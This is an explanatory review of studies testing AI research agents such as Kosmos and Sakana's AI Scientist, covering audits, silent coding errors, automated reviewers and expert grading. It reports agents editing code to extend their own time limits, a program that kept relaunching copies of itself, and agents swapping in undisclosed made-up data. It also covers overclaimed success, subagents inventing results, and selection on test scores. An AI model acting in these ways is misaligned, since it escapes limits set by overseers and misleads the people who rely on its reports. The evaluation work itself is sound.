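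The paper presents seven results, three of which reproduce findings that people had already made. In one case, Kosmos received unpublished measurements of chemicals in the brains of cooled mice. It reached the same main conclusion as the original researchers, and nine of its fifteen leading chemicals were also on their list. It also ruled out an alternative explanation, though Mitchener and colleagues say the data could not settle whether that explanation was correct.

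The most original result concerns the entorhinal cortex, a brain region that Alzheimer's disease damages early. In ageing mice, Kosmos found reduced activity of genes for flippases, enzymes that keep a certain fat on the inner side of the cell membrane. When this fat appears on the outside, immune cells treat it as a signal to engulf the cell. Kosmos proposed that this makes the region's neurons vulnerable. The researchers who collected the data had not noticed the pattern. It also appeared, more weakly, in another group's mouse data, and human data from early Alzheimer's showed a similar trend. But all of these datasets measure gene activity, so they don't show that the fat is exposed or that immune cells destroy the neurons.

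The published prompts show that people did much of the work before each run. For a study of solar cells, they warned Kosmos that it had previously miscalculated a standard performance measure and told it to prefer the values in a summary table. In a diabetes study, Mitchener and colleagues say that Kosmos devised a scoring formula for genetic variants "without explicit instruction". The formula multiplies the probability that a variant is causal by a score for agreement between datasets and experimental support. But the prompt already included instructions to rank variants by all of these criteria, so Kosmos chose only how to combine them.

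### An audit of 102 statements

To measure accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues asked expert scientists to judge whether each of 102 statements from three reports was supported or refuted. The experts could not see the code or the papers that Kosmos had cited for these statements. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and the total of 102.

| Type of statement | Supported | Count | What the experts did |
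|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 | Repeated the analysis with their own code |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 | Searched for support in published work |
| Synthesis | 57.9% | 11 of 19 | Judged whether the conclusion followed from the results |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 | |

With only 19 synthesis statements, the true rate for that type could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. It is still the most important of the three rates, because synthesis statements are interpretations of the results. Kosmos can find a difference between two groups of mice by running a standard test, but any discovery would be in the explanation of that difference.

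One refuted statement concerned membrane fats in the cooled mice. A certain type of fat made up 31.0% of a class of these fats, compared with 30.0% in mice kept warm. Kosmos interpreted the difference as an adaptation that could protect membranes in the cold. The expert objected that the untreated control mice fell in between, at 30.6%, and did not differ significantly from either group. The change might also be too small to affect the membrane. Mitchener and colleagues suspect that Kosmos tends to confuse statistical significance with scientific value.

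The synthesis rate may even be too high. Experts were instructed to assume that the underlying results were correct and to judge only the reasoning, but some of the results were wrong. Kosmos reported a strong correlation between two measurements after mixing up the values for some of the mice, and the expert who repeated the analysis found no significant relationship. If Kosmos had drawn a sensible conclusion from the false correlation, an expert following the instructions would have marked it as supported.

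Each discovery in a report rests on about 25 claims. At the audit's overall error rate, around five of them would be wrong, and the report would not indicate which. Readers can check each claim through the links to code and papers, but Mitchener and colleagues say this takes considerable time and expertise, and that no automatic method can do it reliably. The audit also did not assess whether Kosmos had chosen analyses worth doing.

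### Errors that do not stop the program

The mixed-up mice are an example of a silent error, in which the code runs normally but produces a plausible wrong answer. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors in an analysis with a known result. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a public dataset on 7,802 eyes treated for wet macular degeneration at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The original researchers had published their code, so Wu and colleagues could compare the agent's work with it line by line.

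Nine of the 27 runs only proposed research questions. In another nine, the agent wrote its own analysis plan from the clinical aims, and in the last nine it received a detailed plan. Seventeen of the 18 analysis runs finished, and their basic estimates of how long patients took to gain or lose vision were nearly identical to the original ones. Most of the problems occurred in the more complex models.

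In one run, a small coding error led to a false medical conclusion. The agent had to divide each eye's follow-up into intervals so that the model could account for changes over time. Its code created too many, producing 83,088 rows of data instead of 35,949, and ran without a warning. The faulty model looked better than the correct one because its concordance, a measure of how well a model predicts which of two eyes will reach an outcome first, was 0.867 instead of 0.749.

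In a related analysis of how long patients kept good vision, the agent got the effect of initial vision backwards, reporting that eyes with better initial vision "paradoxically" kept good vision for less time. A doctor who relied on this could schedule extra check-ups for the wrong patients. The cause was visible only in the code and the number of rows, not in the summary.

Repeating an analysis does not necessarily expose errors of this kind. In seven of the nine runs where the agent wrote its own plan, it analysed 5,794 eyes for the first outcome instead of 5,978. Wu and colleagues traced the loss to a strict inequality, which excludes cases exactly on a boundary (for example, "greater than" instead of "greater than or equal to"). The missing 184 eyes made little difference to the main result in most of these runs, but a majority vote among the nine would have produced the wrong number.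 Robin's consensus of ten Finch analyses has the same weakness, since it can remove random variation but not a mistake that most of the analyses share.

The agent also sometimes wrote code that contradicted a good plan. One of the two best plans excluded the number of injections from a statistical model, but the agent's code included it. The same happened in several runs where people had written the plan and explained the reason for the exclusion. The agent seldom questioned its methods. None of the original runs tested whether the data met the statistical model's assumptions, although some of the data did not. When Wu and colleagues later asked for diagnostic checks, the agent carried them out in 17 of 18 runs, so missing skill was only part of the problem. The study covers one AI model and one carefully cleaned dataset, and error rates may be quite different for others.

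Similar errors occur in drug research. *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, 2026), an article in BioPharma Dive, describes a chemistry agent that made a small mistake while checking whether a molecule had a known side effect on the liver or bile ducts, and kept going. Mukherjee worries that a wrong answer can become the basis for the next decision, including which tools the agent uses and what evidence it considers.

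This can happen when an agent passes the wrong molecule to a tool. Chemistry software usually represents a molecule as a string of characters, and a single wrong character can produce another valid molecule. Changing CCO to CCN, for example, changes ethanol to ethylamine. A database will return correct information about either, so an agent that enters the wrong string gets a result that looks normal but describes the wrong molecule.

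*DrugCoding* (2026), which introduces a specialised programming agent for drug discovery, reports how often agents make such mistakes. On one benchmark, three general coding agents each used the wrong molecule or pair of molecules in 398 to 494 actions, despite choosing the right sequence of tools. Each failed by choosing the wrong tools only about 60 times. The specialised agent made 111 errors of the first kind and 14 of the second. On a second benchmark, it failed eight times, and two scientific agents failed 13 and 15 times. None of those failures involved a crash or a badly formed command.

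## Sakana's AI Scientist: papers written from start to finish

The AI Scientist, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI with several university groups, goes from a broad topic to a finished paper and then reviews it. Kosmos, by contrast, produces reports that someone still has to turn into papers. The AI Scientist works on machine learning, where an experiment usually means training a small model.

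### The first version and its template

Sakana released the first version in August 2024, and *The AI Scientist* (2024) put the cost at about $15 per paper. The user supplies a template, which is a working program that trains a simple model, and one or two sample ideas. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, describe what happens next:

1. A language model proposes changes to the program and rates each idea for interest, novelty and feasibility. It searches Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, and drops ideas that look too similar to published work.
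2. Aider, a coding assistant, edits the program to test an idea. If the program crashes, Aider reads the error message and tries again, up to four times.
3. The system runs up to five experiments in sequence and keeps notes on the results.
4. It fills in a blank conference paper section by section from these notes, and searches for papers to cite.
5. An automated reviewer scores the paper and recommends acceptance or rejection.

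Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested this version independently, using GPT-4o, in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. Their topic was recommender systems that use less energy, and an undergraduate spent about 15 hours writing the template. The system labelled all 12 ideas as novel, including the two the researchers had supplied. Several of the 12 were well known, such as micro-batching, a standard way of training on a few examples at a time.

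Five of the 12 experiments (42%) failed because of coding errors. Some of the others ran but gave meaningless results. One was meant to test an energy-saving form of cross-validation, a method that trains and tests a model on several different splits of the data. The experiment was supposed to compare two, three, four and five splits, but the code always used two. The code also never reran the standard method, so the energy-saving version appeared to perform better, although by design it can only save energy.

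The seven completed experiments produced seven papers, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers. One still had the placeholder "Conclusions Here". The automated reviewer rejected all seven but missed the most serious errors. Beel and colleagues compared the output to the work of "an unmotivated undergraduate student rushing to meet a deadline". They were impressed, though, that the seven papers cost $42 in total model fees and took about three and a half hours of human work each.

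### A tree of experiments

These results are from a 2024 system, much of which Sakana has since replaced. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version that needs no template. It starts with a proposal resembling a paper's abstract, searches the literature while developing the proposal, and writes its code from scratch.

The first version built each experiment on the previous one, so an early mistake could spoil everything that followed. The second version explores a tree of alternatives, in which each node is a complete attempt with a plan, a program, results and charts. The system marks a node as buggy if its program crashes or if a model that can read images finds a chart misleading or unlabelled. It then picks several nodes, repairs the buggy ones and refines the promising ones, and runs the new attempts in parallel.

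The search has four stages: getting a basic program to work, tuning its settings, running the main experiments, and removing components one at a time to see which matter. After each stage, a language model picks the best node as the starting point for the next. For the papers described below, the search was limited to 21 nodes in the first stage and 12 in each of the others. The system also repeats selected experiments with different random seeds to show how much the results vary by chance. It takes from several hours to 15 hours to produce a paper.

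### How reliable is the automated reviewer?

Sakana also rebuilt the reviewer, which now writes five reviews with OpenAI's o4-mini and combines them into a decision. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026), the version of the work published in *Nature*, compared the reviewer's decisions with those of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The comparison used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepted and the share of rejected papers that it also rejected. The reviewer scored 66% on papers from 2025, which o4-mini could not have seen in training. The two human committees in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment also scored 66% when their decisions were compared with each other.

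But the automated reviewer makes different mistakes from human reviewers. It accepted 52% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, whereas the second NeurIPS committee accepted 17% of those the first had rejected. It was also much less likely to reject a good paper (17% against 52%). This leniency is a drawback when the reviewer has to filter the output of a system that can produce hundreds of papers.

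The reviewer's strictness also depends on the model and the prompt. In Yamada and colleagues' tests, telling it to reject papers when uncertain cut wrong acceptances from 45% to 18% but raised wrong rejections from 15% to 41%. With GPT-4o in place of o4-mini, it rejected 88% of accepted papers. Beel and colleagues saw similar strictness in the first version's reviewer, which rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including four that human reviewers had accepted.

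Lu and colleagues use the reviewer's scores to argue that newer language models write better papers. The trend is clear, but it is based on only three to six papers per model. The reviewer also reads only the finished paper, so it would score an invented experiment as highly as a real one if the description was convincing.

### Three papers at a workshop

The researchers submitted three of the system's papers for human review at an ICLR 2025 workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which collects deep-learning ideas that did not work as hoped. The organisers agreed beforehand. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones.

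| Paper's topic | Ideas | Experiment attempts | Drafts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining known parts in new ways | 25 (shared pool) | 8 | 24 | Above the threshold (scores 6, 7, 6) |
| Mislabelled training data | 25 (shared pool) | 6 | 7 | Below |
| Detecting crop pests | 136 | 16 | 6 | Below |

The successful paper's average review score of 6.33 put it in the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it, but the researchers withdrew it, as they had planned to do with all three papers whatever the outcome.

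Members of the team chose one idea, one experiment attempt and one draft for each submission, but no one edited the papers. The team checked that the idea suited the workshop and was within the system's abilities, and that the code tested the stated hypothesis. They also checked the citations and figures, found the pest dataset, and steered the prompt towards practical fields such as agriculture.

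Lu and colleagues correctly reply that the system would have written the same three papers without this filtering, along with many others and at greater cost. But somebody still had to recognise the best of 24 drafts. An autonomous system would have to do this itself, and the automated reviewer's record gives little reason to think it could.

The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. Three papers of average quality would have had a 97% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.3³), and on average two would have got in. The test therefore shows that the system can sometimes write an ordinary workshop paper, if people choose which one to send. The researchers similarly judged one paper good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference.

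Peer review is a weak check on correctness, as this paper illustrates. It tested whether a neural network gets better at handling new arithmetic expressions if training penalises large jumps between the representations of successive symbols. The penalty did not help, which suited a workshop on negative results. But when the researchers examined the code, they found that about 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data, so the test was a poor measure of how well the network handles new expressions.

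The workshop reviewers asked for a better explanation of the idea and broader experiments. One of them, who gave the paper a 7, thought the penalty applied to the network's hidden state (its running memory of the sequence), but the code applied it to the representations of the input symbols. The paper described this unclearly, so the reviewer recommended a method that nobody had tested.

### What still goes wrong

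The supplement to the *Nature* paper covers tests of the template-based version with four language models on three topics. In total, 269 of 616 ideas (44%) led to a complete paper. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished 81 of 154 and GPT-4o only 43, partly because it struggled with the typesetting language. The automated reviewer's average scores ranged from 1.1 to 3.4 out of 10, and the best paper got a 5, a borderline accept.

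Yamada and colleagues list faults from both versions. The system often proposes similar ideas in different runs, and its more creative ones tend to be too hard for it to implement. It struggles to make fair comparisons, for example between models of equal size. In language-modelling experiments, it sometimes gave the model the words it was supposed to predict, which produced excellent but meaningless scores. One of its papers reported a "3.3% improvement" when the error had risen from 0.090 to 0.093. The same paper named the wrong graphics processors because the system had no information about the hardware and guessed.

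Some faults concern safety more than quality. When an experiment exceeded its time limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. One program kept launching new copies of itself.

The researchers advise treating the papers as hints for people to follow up. They also think the system lacks the judgment to tell an important anomaly from a bug. But one of its ideas offers some evidence of originality, because it closely resembled work that a human team later published in a physics journal. The human team's paper was well received, and it carried out the idea better than the system had.

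### Isolating four faults

Lists like this show that a fault occurs, but not how often or why. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, designed experiments to isolate four suspected faults. They tested the second AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory, another open-source system, on a task they invented so that the underlying models could not have memorised it. The task is to classify sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red".

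Luo and colleagues tested whether the systems prefer easy benchmarks by making 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, giving them random names and shuffling the list. The systems had to choose four. In one condition they also saw the best previous score on each dataset, which was higher for easier datasets and was their only clue to difficulty. The AI Scientist chose datasets from the easiest of five groups 18% of the time without the scores, close to the 20% expected by chance, and 47% of the time with them. Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list in about 80% of runs, regardless of difficulty.

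The test for data leakage relied on false labels. If a researcher randomly flips 20% of the labels in a test set, even a model that has learned the rule perfectly will score only about 80%. A much higher score suggests that the system has looked at the test labels. The AI Scientist exceeded the limit in five of 20 runs, with three perfect scores, but its code showed no sign that it had done so. It had replaced the dataset with a smaller sample or with data it had made up. Its papers did not always disclose this, an omission that would mislead readers as badly as real leakage. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in two of its 20 runs and disclosed neither.

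For the third fault, choosing a flattering metric, the researchers needed two equally reasonable measures that would disagree. They defined shape-weighted accuracy as

Σ cᵢrᵢ / Σ cᵢ

where cᵢ is the number of different shapes in sequence i, and rᵢ is 1 if the model classifies it correctly and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model gets a sequence with four shapes right and a sequence with one shape wrong. Its ordinary accuracy is 50%, but its shape-weighted accuracy is 4/5, or 80%. Colour-weighted accuracy works the same way with colours. By flipping labels only on sequences with many shapes, or only on those with many colours, the researchers could lower one measure more than the other. A system that picks flattering metrics would then report only the higher one.

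Neither system did this consistently. When the instructions listed shape-weighted accuracy first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, even when the other measure was higher. With the order reversed, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist also often reported both, but in many runs it substituted its own measures. These choices were arbitrary rather than dishonest.

The fourth experiment found the most serious fault. Machine-learning researchers normally use a validation set to choose between methods and keep the test set for a single final measurement. If they choose by test score instead, they partly select for luck. For example, if five methods each have a true accuracy of 70% and each is measured on its own 1,000 test examples, the highest of the five scores will average nearly 72%.

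Luo and colleagues took five finished experiments from each of 20 projects, ranked from best to worst on training, validation and test scores alike. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the best experiment by validation had the worst test result. A system that ignores test scores would make the same choices as before. The AI Scientist did not:

| Experiment chosen | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
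|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 82% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 0% | 49% |

Agent Laboratory showed the same bias less strongly. The rate at which it chose the best experiment fell from 78.5% to 43.5%. In the AI Scientist, the bias comes from a step the tree search depends on, in which a language model compares finished attempts and picks the best one. The more attempts it compares, the more luck can inflate the chosen attempt's score, and the paper doesn't have to report the rejected ones. Developers could reduce the problem by hiding test results until the end.

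Finally, Luo and colleagues asked a language model to detect the four faults in the systems' projects, some of which they had altered to include these faults. Half of the projects had the fault being tested for. Given only the paper, which is all the workshop reviewers had, the model was right 51% of the time, no better than guessing. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time, but it wrongly flagged 30% of the projects without the fault.

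### Four ideas, one paper

Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra of the research group Lossfunk tried a simpler harness. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, they describe six agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro that share a folder of files, with Claude Code writing the programs and the paper. Reviewer prompts narrowed down the agents' ideas, and the two researchers made the final choice of four after consulting authors of the papers that had inspired them. Three of the four attempts failed. The researchers identified six recurring problems:

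- **Outdated habits.** An agent kept returning to an abandoned software library for the card game Hanabi, despite instructions to use another.
- **Drift from the plan.** When a new planning method had completed less than 1% of its training steps in an hour, Claude Code replaced it with a simpler standard method.
- **Lost context.** Agents made up new settings instead of using the agreed ones, and forgot the original motivation when outlining the paper.
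- **Overclaiming.** They reported success after obvious failures and called ordinary work "the first ever paper" in its field.
- **Missing expertise.** They went on to compare methods even though the baseline was performing 95% below its known level.
- **Poor experimental judgment.** One test was so easy that the new method and the baseline both did almost perfectly, so it could not show which was better.

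The successful project tested whether inconsistent answers from a language model reveal an attempt to get around its safety training, and the test exposed a basic weakness in this detection method. Trehan and Chopra acknowledge that four attempts without controlled comparisons cannot show how common each problem is. But Sakana's researchers found several of the same problems in a very different harness, which suggests that these problems come at least partly from the language models.

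The paper appeared at Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025 that required an AI system as first author. On the conference's disclosure form, Trehan and Chopra reported that AI did at least 95% of the writing and that people did only a final check and minor copy-editing. In a later account, they describe two rounds of editing by a person working with Claude Code, one of them to tone down exaggerated claims. A person also noticed faulty output that the agents had missed. A percentage barely reflects such contributions, even though they can determine whether a paper is sound.

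### What Agents4Science recorded

Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025) describes the event as a way to observe what AI can do in research, even if the papers turned out to be "instructive failures". *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 253 complete submissions and accepted 48. Three language models reviewed every paper, and human experts reviewed the 79 with the highest scores. The models' standards differed widely. On a scale of 1 to 6, GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.30 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.23. More than half of the submissions cited at least one reference that an automatic search could not find.

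Authors had to estimate the AI's share of the work at four stages: hypothesis, design, analysis and writing. They reported a larger AI share in analysis and writing than in hypothesis and design. They put the AI's share at 95% or more at every stage in 23.3% of submissions, but in only 14.9% of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues conclude that better papers tended to involve more human work.

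The evidence for this is thin. The percentages correspond to about 59 submissions and seven acceptances, so roughly 12% of the almost fully automated papers were accepted, compared with about 21% of the rest. With so few papers, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The difference nearly disappears in the wider group of papers in which AI did most of the work at every stage, which made up 56.7% of submissions and 55.3% of accepted papers. All of these figures are based on the authors' own estimates, which can leave out important human work, as the Lossfunk paper shows.

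## Two unpublished research questions given to agents for six days

Kirgis and colleagues set the task themselves, saved the complete logs and documented every human intervention, so they did not have to rely on authors' estimates of the AI's share of the work, as Agents4Science did. They call their form of expert grading a shadow evaluation because the agent shadows the original study without seeing it. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), the idea came from co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

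### The two questions

David Africa and Konstantinos Voudouris of the institute supplied a question about chatbot personas. A persona is a stable pattern of behaviour, such as a tendency to be formal or cautious. Developers can change it with written instructions, which is unreliable, or by retraining the model, which is expensive. Africa and Voudouris wanted to know whether one could split a persona into separate traits and control each one by editing the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

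One way to do this is to train a copy of the model on cheerful text and subtract the original weights from the new ones. The difference is a direction in which the model becomes more cheerful. If traits combine as directions do, a developer could mix them:

new weights = original weights + a × cheerful direction + b × formal direction

Here a and b set the strength of each trait. The agent had to produce a method that works on the weights, evidence on whether the traits are independent, and at least one test of whether they affect a behaviour it had not trained.

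Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto supplied a question about TabPFN, a model that reads table rows with known answers and predicts the answers for new rows in one pass. Its accuracy can fall without warning if the new rows come from different conditions, for example if a hospital starts using it on much older patients. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy has materially worsened.

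This is difficult because nobody yet knows the right answers for the new rows, and because many changes are harmless. For example, converting a column from pounds to kilograms changes every number in it but doesn't necessarily hurt the predictions. The method also had to exploit how TabPFN works and be useless or worse on other kinds of model.

Both questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set budgets they thought sufficient.

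### The set-up and three interventions

Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, running in an open-source harness, OpenClaw. It had $3,000 of model credit, a separate allowance for graphics processors (GPUs) to run experiments, a Linux machine and full access to the web. It could start subagents, copies of the model with their own instructions, and could check its remaining time and money at any time. One subagent acted as a reviewer and saw only the finished paper and the NeurIPS review form. The agent also had instructions to send its drafts to three outside AI reviewing services.

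People intervened three times, but did not help with the research itself. They patched a bug that made OpenClaw crash while handling the model's reasoning. After the patch, the harness restarted the session instead, 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the personas run, and the agent lost some of its context each time. Near the end of the original five days, the agents' own reviewer had rated both drafts "Weak Reject", so the team gave the agents a sixth day. The team also asked for a more readable rewrite because the drafts were close to incomprehensible.

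### Two rejections

Africa reviewed the personas paper and Nguyen the TabPFN paper, as they would for a conference.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

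In the personas paper, the agent picked five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) without a principled reason, and its results did not extend to ten traits. It trained the model on text typical of a trait and then measured success mainly by counting words typical of that trait, so the score could rise even if the model had learned little more than vocabulary. The method was also no better than activation steering, an existing technique that changes a model's internal signals while it runs, when both had the same capacity. Africa could not see what problem the new method solved.

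The TabPFN paper had two negative findings. The first was that no alarm can detect a change in the relationship between the rows and the answers if the rows look the same. This hardly needs an experiment, since an alarm that monitors only the rows has no change to detect. The second was that signals from inside TabPFN give no advantage over methods that work on any model. The agent based this on a handful of signals it had designed itself, and Nguyen called the inference "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". In Nguyen's experience, these particular signals do fail, so the objection was to the general conclusion.

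The agent also proposed its own alarm, which largely repeated two published methods. The alarm's AUC was 0.76 on artificial changes to the data and 0.60 on real ones, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

Both reviewers were nevertheless impressed by the literature reviews, and said the agents' initial hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. Africa thought one result might be significant. Earlier research had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The agent trained a model only on the style of such answers, and the model did not misbehave more widely. That may be a real finding, but Africa suspected that the lack of misbehaviour was largely due to the agent's small training sets.

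### How the runs went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues identify five failure modes in the logs, starting with poor judgment about what publishable research requires. In pilot runs, the agents had settled on an approach too early. The team therefore told them to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough. The personas agent planned to explore three methods over about 42 hours. It tried only one, saw some basic positive results and stopped exploring after five hours.

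The agents also dropped their best ideas after tests too small to be conclusive. The personas agent aimed to show that traits carry over to behaviours it had not trained, but gave up when an early test found no effect. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly based on tests with artificial data.

Small tests can miss real effects. Suppose a new method beats its rival on 70% of datasets. In a test on ten datasets, it would have to win on at least nine to be significantly better at the usual 5% level, and the chance of that is only about 15%. If six such methods were each tested this way, there would be a 38% chance that all six failed. The agents began with their most ambitious ideas, so each hasty rejection left them with a less interesting one.

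When an idea failed, the agents rarely looked for a stronger test or reframed the question, as a human researcher might have. Kirgis and colleagues count this lack of creative problem-solving as a separate failure. Africa observed during the run that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded them. The co-authors disagree about whether the cause was a lack of creativity or an inability to let go of an early conclusion.

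The agents also never abandoned a direction and started again. They reran experiments and added checks, but neither gave the problem to a new subagent without the earlier attempts in its context, although they could have. With more than 100 hours left, the TabPFN agent decided to write a paper about why its approaches don't work, and never revised that decision. The task may have encouraged this, because it required a paper and did not allow the agent to report that it had no answer.

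The agents made these problems worse by using their resources poorly. The personas agent spent just over a third of its model budget and the TabPFN agent about 40%, although both were encouraged to use the rest. One of them declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models learn how long work takes from human writing, and so do not account for their ability to revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours.

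Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. On a long task, the harness has to compress earlier parts of the record so that the model can still read it, which can remove instructions or weaken their effect. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Each agent had one credit for refine.ink, the strongest of the outside reviewing services, but only one agent used it. The personas paper had no charts in its main text, compared with 15 in the human researchers' paper, and it cited 16 works, compared with 52.

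### Better at criticism than at repair

The agents' own reviewer had found many of the faults that the experts later raised.

| Weakness | Human expert | Agent's own reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Personas: choice of traits | Hand-picked | Hand-picked, and the easiest possible case |
| Personas: counting typical words | Weak and possibly circular | May measure topic instead of style |
| Personas: writing | Dense and heavily hedged | Long hedged passage arguing with imaginary reviewers |
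| TabPFN: general negative claim | A huge leap from a few failures | Six home-made statistics cannot establish it |
| TabPFN: originality | Repeats earlier methods | Off-the-shelf, largely confirms what people believed |
| TabPFN: comparison with rivals | Rebuilt a rival method although its code was public | Relies on rebuilt versions instead of released code |

Over about fifteen rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats until they had acknowledged the paper's weaknesses, but they did not fix them. They also had trouble telling serious criticisms from trivial ones, since a review might list a fatal problem with the data next to a dozen small complaints. When the outside services gave conflicting reviews, both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient service, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, and cited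 its favourable verdicts on early drafts in their final reports.

Kirgis and colleagues describe this as a gap between generating research and verifying it. If an AI reviewer can reliably recognise good research, developers could use this gap by rewarding a model in training for work the reviewer rates highly, and the model might improve quickly.

But the experiment can't show whether the reviewer recognises good research, because both papers it reviewed deserved rejection. A reviewer that rejected everything would have been right both times. It was also more lenient than the experts, giving mostly "Weak Reject" verdicts to papers that they rejected outright. Sakana's automated reviewer accepted about half of the papers that a leading conference had rejected, which is a reason for caution. A simple first check would have been to give the agents' reviewer the two human papers as well.

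### What went well

Apart from the OpenClaw bug, the agents completed every engineering step without help. They ran hundreds of experiments over hundreds of GPU hours, retrieved reviews by email and typeset complete papers. In the TabPFN run, four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, and the agent found the cause and fixed it. Each agent supplied a single script that reproduces all the results in its paper.

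The agents were also honest about negative results. Both started with claims that would have made more attractive papers and withdrew them when the evidence contradicted them. Late in its run, the personas agent tested a rival method with the same training budget as its own, and the result overturned its main claim. The TabPFN agent got a result that seemed to reverse its negative conclusion, but checked the statistics and found an error. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught all five.

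Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' code and the records of their model calls and found no significant reward hacking, which they define as misleading the reviewer into giving a high score to an attractive but unsupported result. Some collaborators thought settling early on a negative result was similar, since it is an easy way to finish. Africa suspected the agent had made choices after seeing the results. The agents also had less to exploit than they would in a task with an automatic score. The worst safety lapse in the logs was minor. One agent saved an access token, which works like a password, in the project's code repository.

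### What the co-authors had predicted

Before the runs, twelve collaborators filled in a survey about what would happen. They knew the harness but not the research questions, and one skipped the question about specific failures.

| Possible outcome | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Expert gives at least a weak accept | 30% (median) | Two rejections |
| Agent takes shortcuts a skilled researcher would not | 10 of 12 said yes | Yes |
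| Agent gets stuck in a loop of errors | 9 of 11 | No |
| Agent selects favourable results | 7 of 11 | None found in the logs |
| Paper has obvious formatting faults | 7 of 11 | Yes |
| Agent misreports an experiment | 4 of 11 | Only subagents, and not in the final papers |
| Self-review is less critical than the experts | 6 of 12 | Yes |

The collaborators correctly predicted that the research would be weak but were too pessimistic about the agents' engineering and honesty. They disagreed widely on the main question, the chance of a weak accept, which two put at 10% or less and one put at 95%. Their median estimate for a more modest success, such as impressing the reviewer without producing an acceptable paper, was 60%. Whether the agents managed this is debatable, since the experts liked some minor findings but thought neither paper had answered its question.

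### Small sample, familiar graders and the harness

Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. An agent that could write an acceptable paper on half of such questions would still fail both attempts a quarter of the time. The reviews do show that neither paper was close to acceptable. But no human researchers attempted the same questions with the same budget and deadline, so it is unclear how much the time limit contributed to the failures. The original authors spent months on their papers and used far more computing. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left much of their budget unspent, and that the experts objected to the choice of experiments, not their number.

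The graders also had a stake in the outcome. In a side comment on the personas paper, Africa wrote that it "basically misses the point of our paper". Critics of the method would expect graders to prefer their own approach in this way. Stephan Rabanser, a co-author of the human TabPFN paper, was on the core team that ran the evaluation. Some members of that team are known for the view that runaway AI self-improvement is unlikely soon, which Kirgis and colleagues disclose as a possible bias.

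On the other hand, anyone can check the page counts, and the agents' own reviewer, which had no rival paper to defend, found many of the same faults. Other experts can grade the personas paper using the released material. The TabPFN paper is harder to check because the human version was still unpublished in August and the team withheld the agent's paper and detailed logs.

The most practical objection is that the test measures the model and the harness together. A reader raised this in a comment on Kapoor and Narayanan's essay, adding that skills such as budgeting time may depend more on the harness. In Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news report, an outside expert also says that a stricter harness would solve some of the problems.

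Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated the TabPFN task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's own harness, on its "ultra" setting, in which several agents work together. If the agent stopped early, another copy of the model reviewed the paper, and the harness restarted the work with that review.

The repeat produced another underpowered study with no new contribution, and the draft had badly formatted figures and no appendices. This time the agent used up the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. The agent improved on the earlier runs in one important way, by finding and using a dataset with a real change in conditions. It also recorded its hypotheses and reported a negative result honestly.

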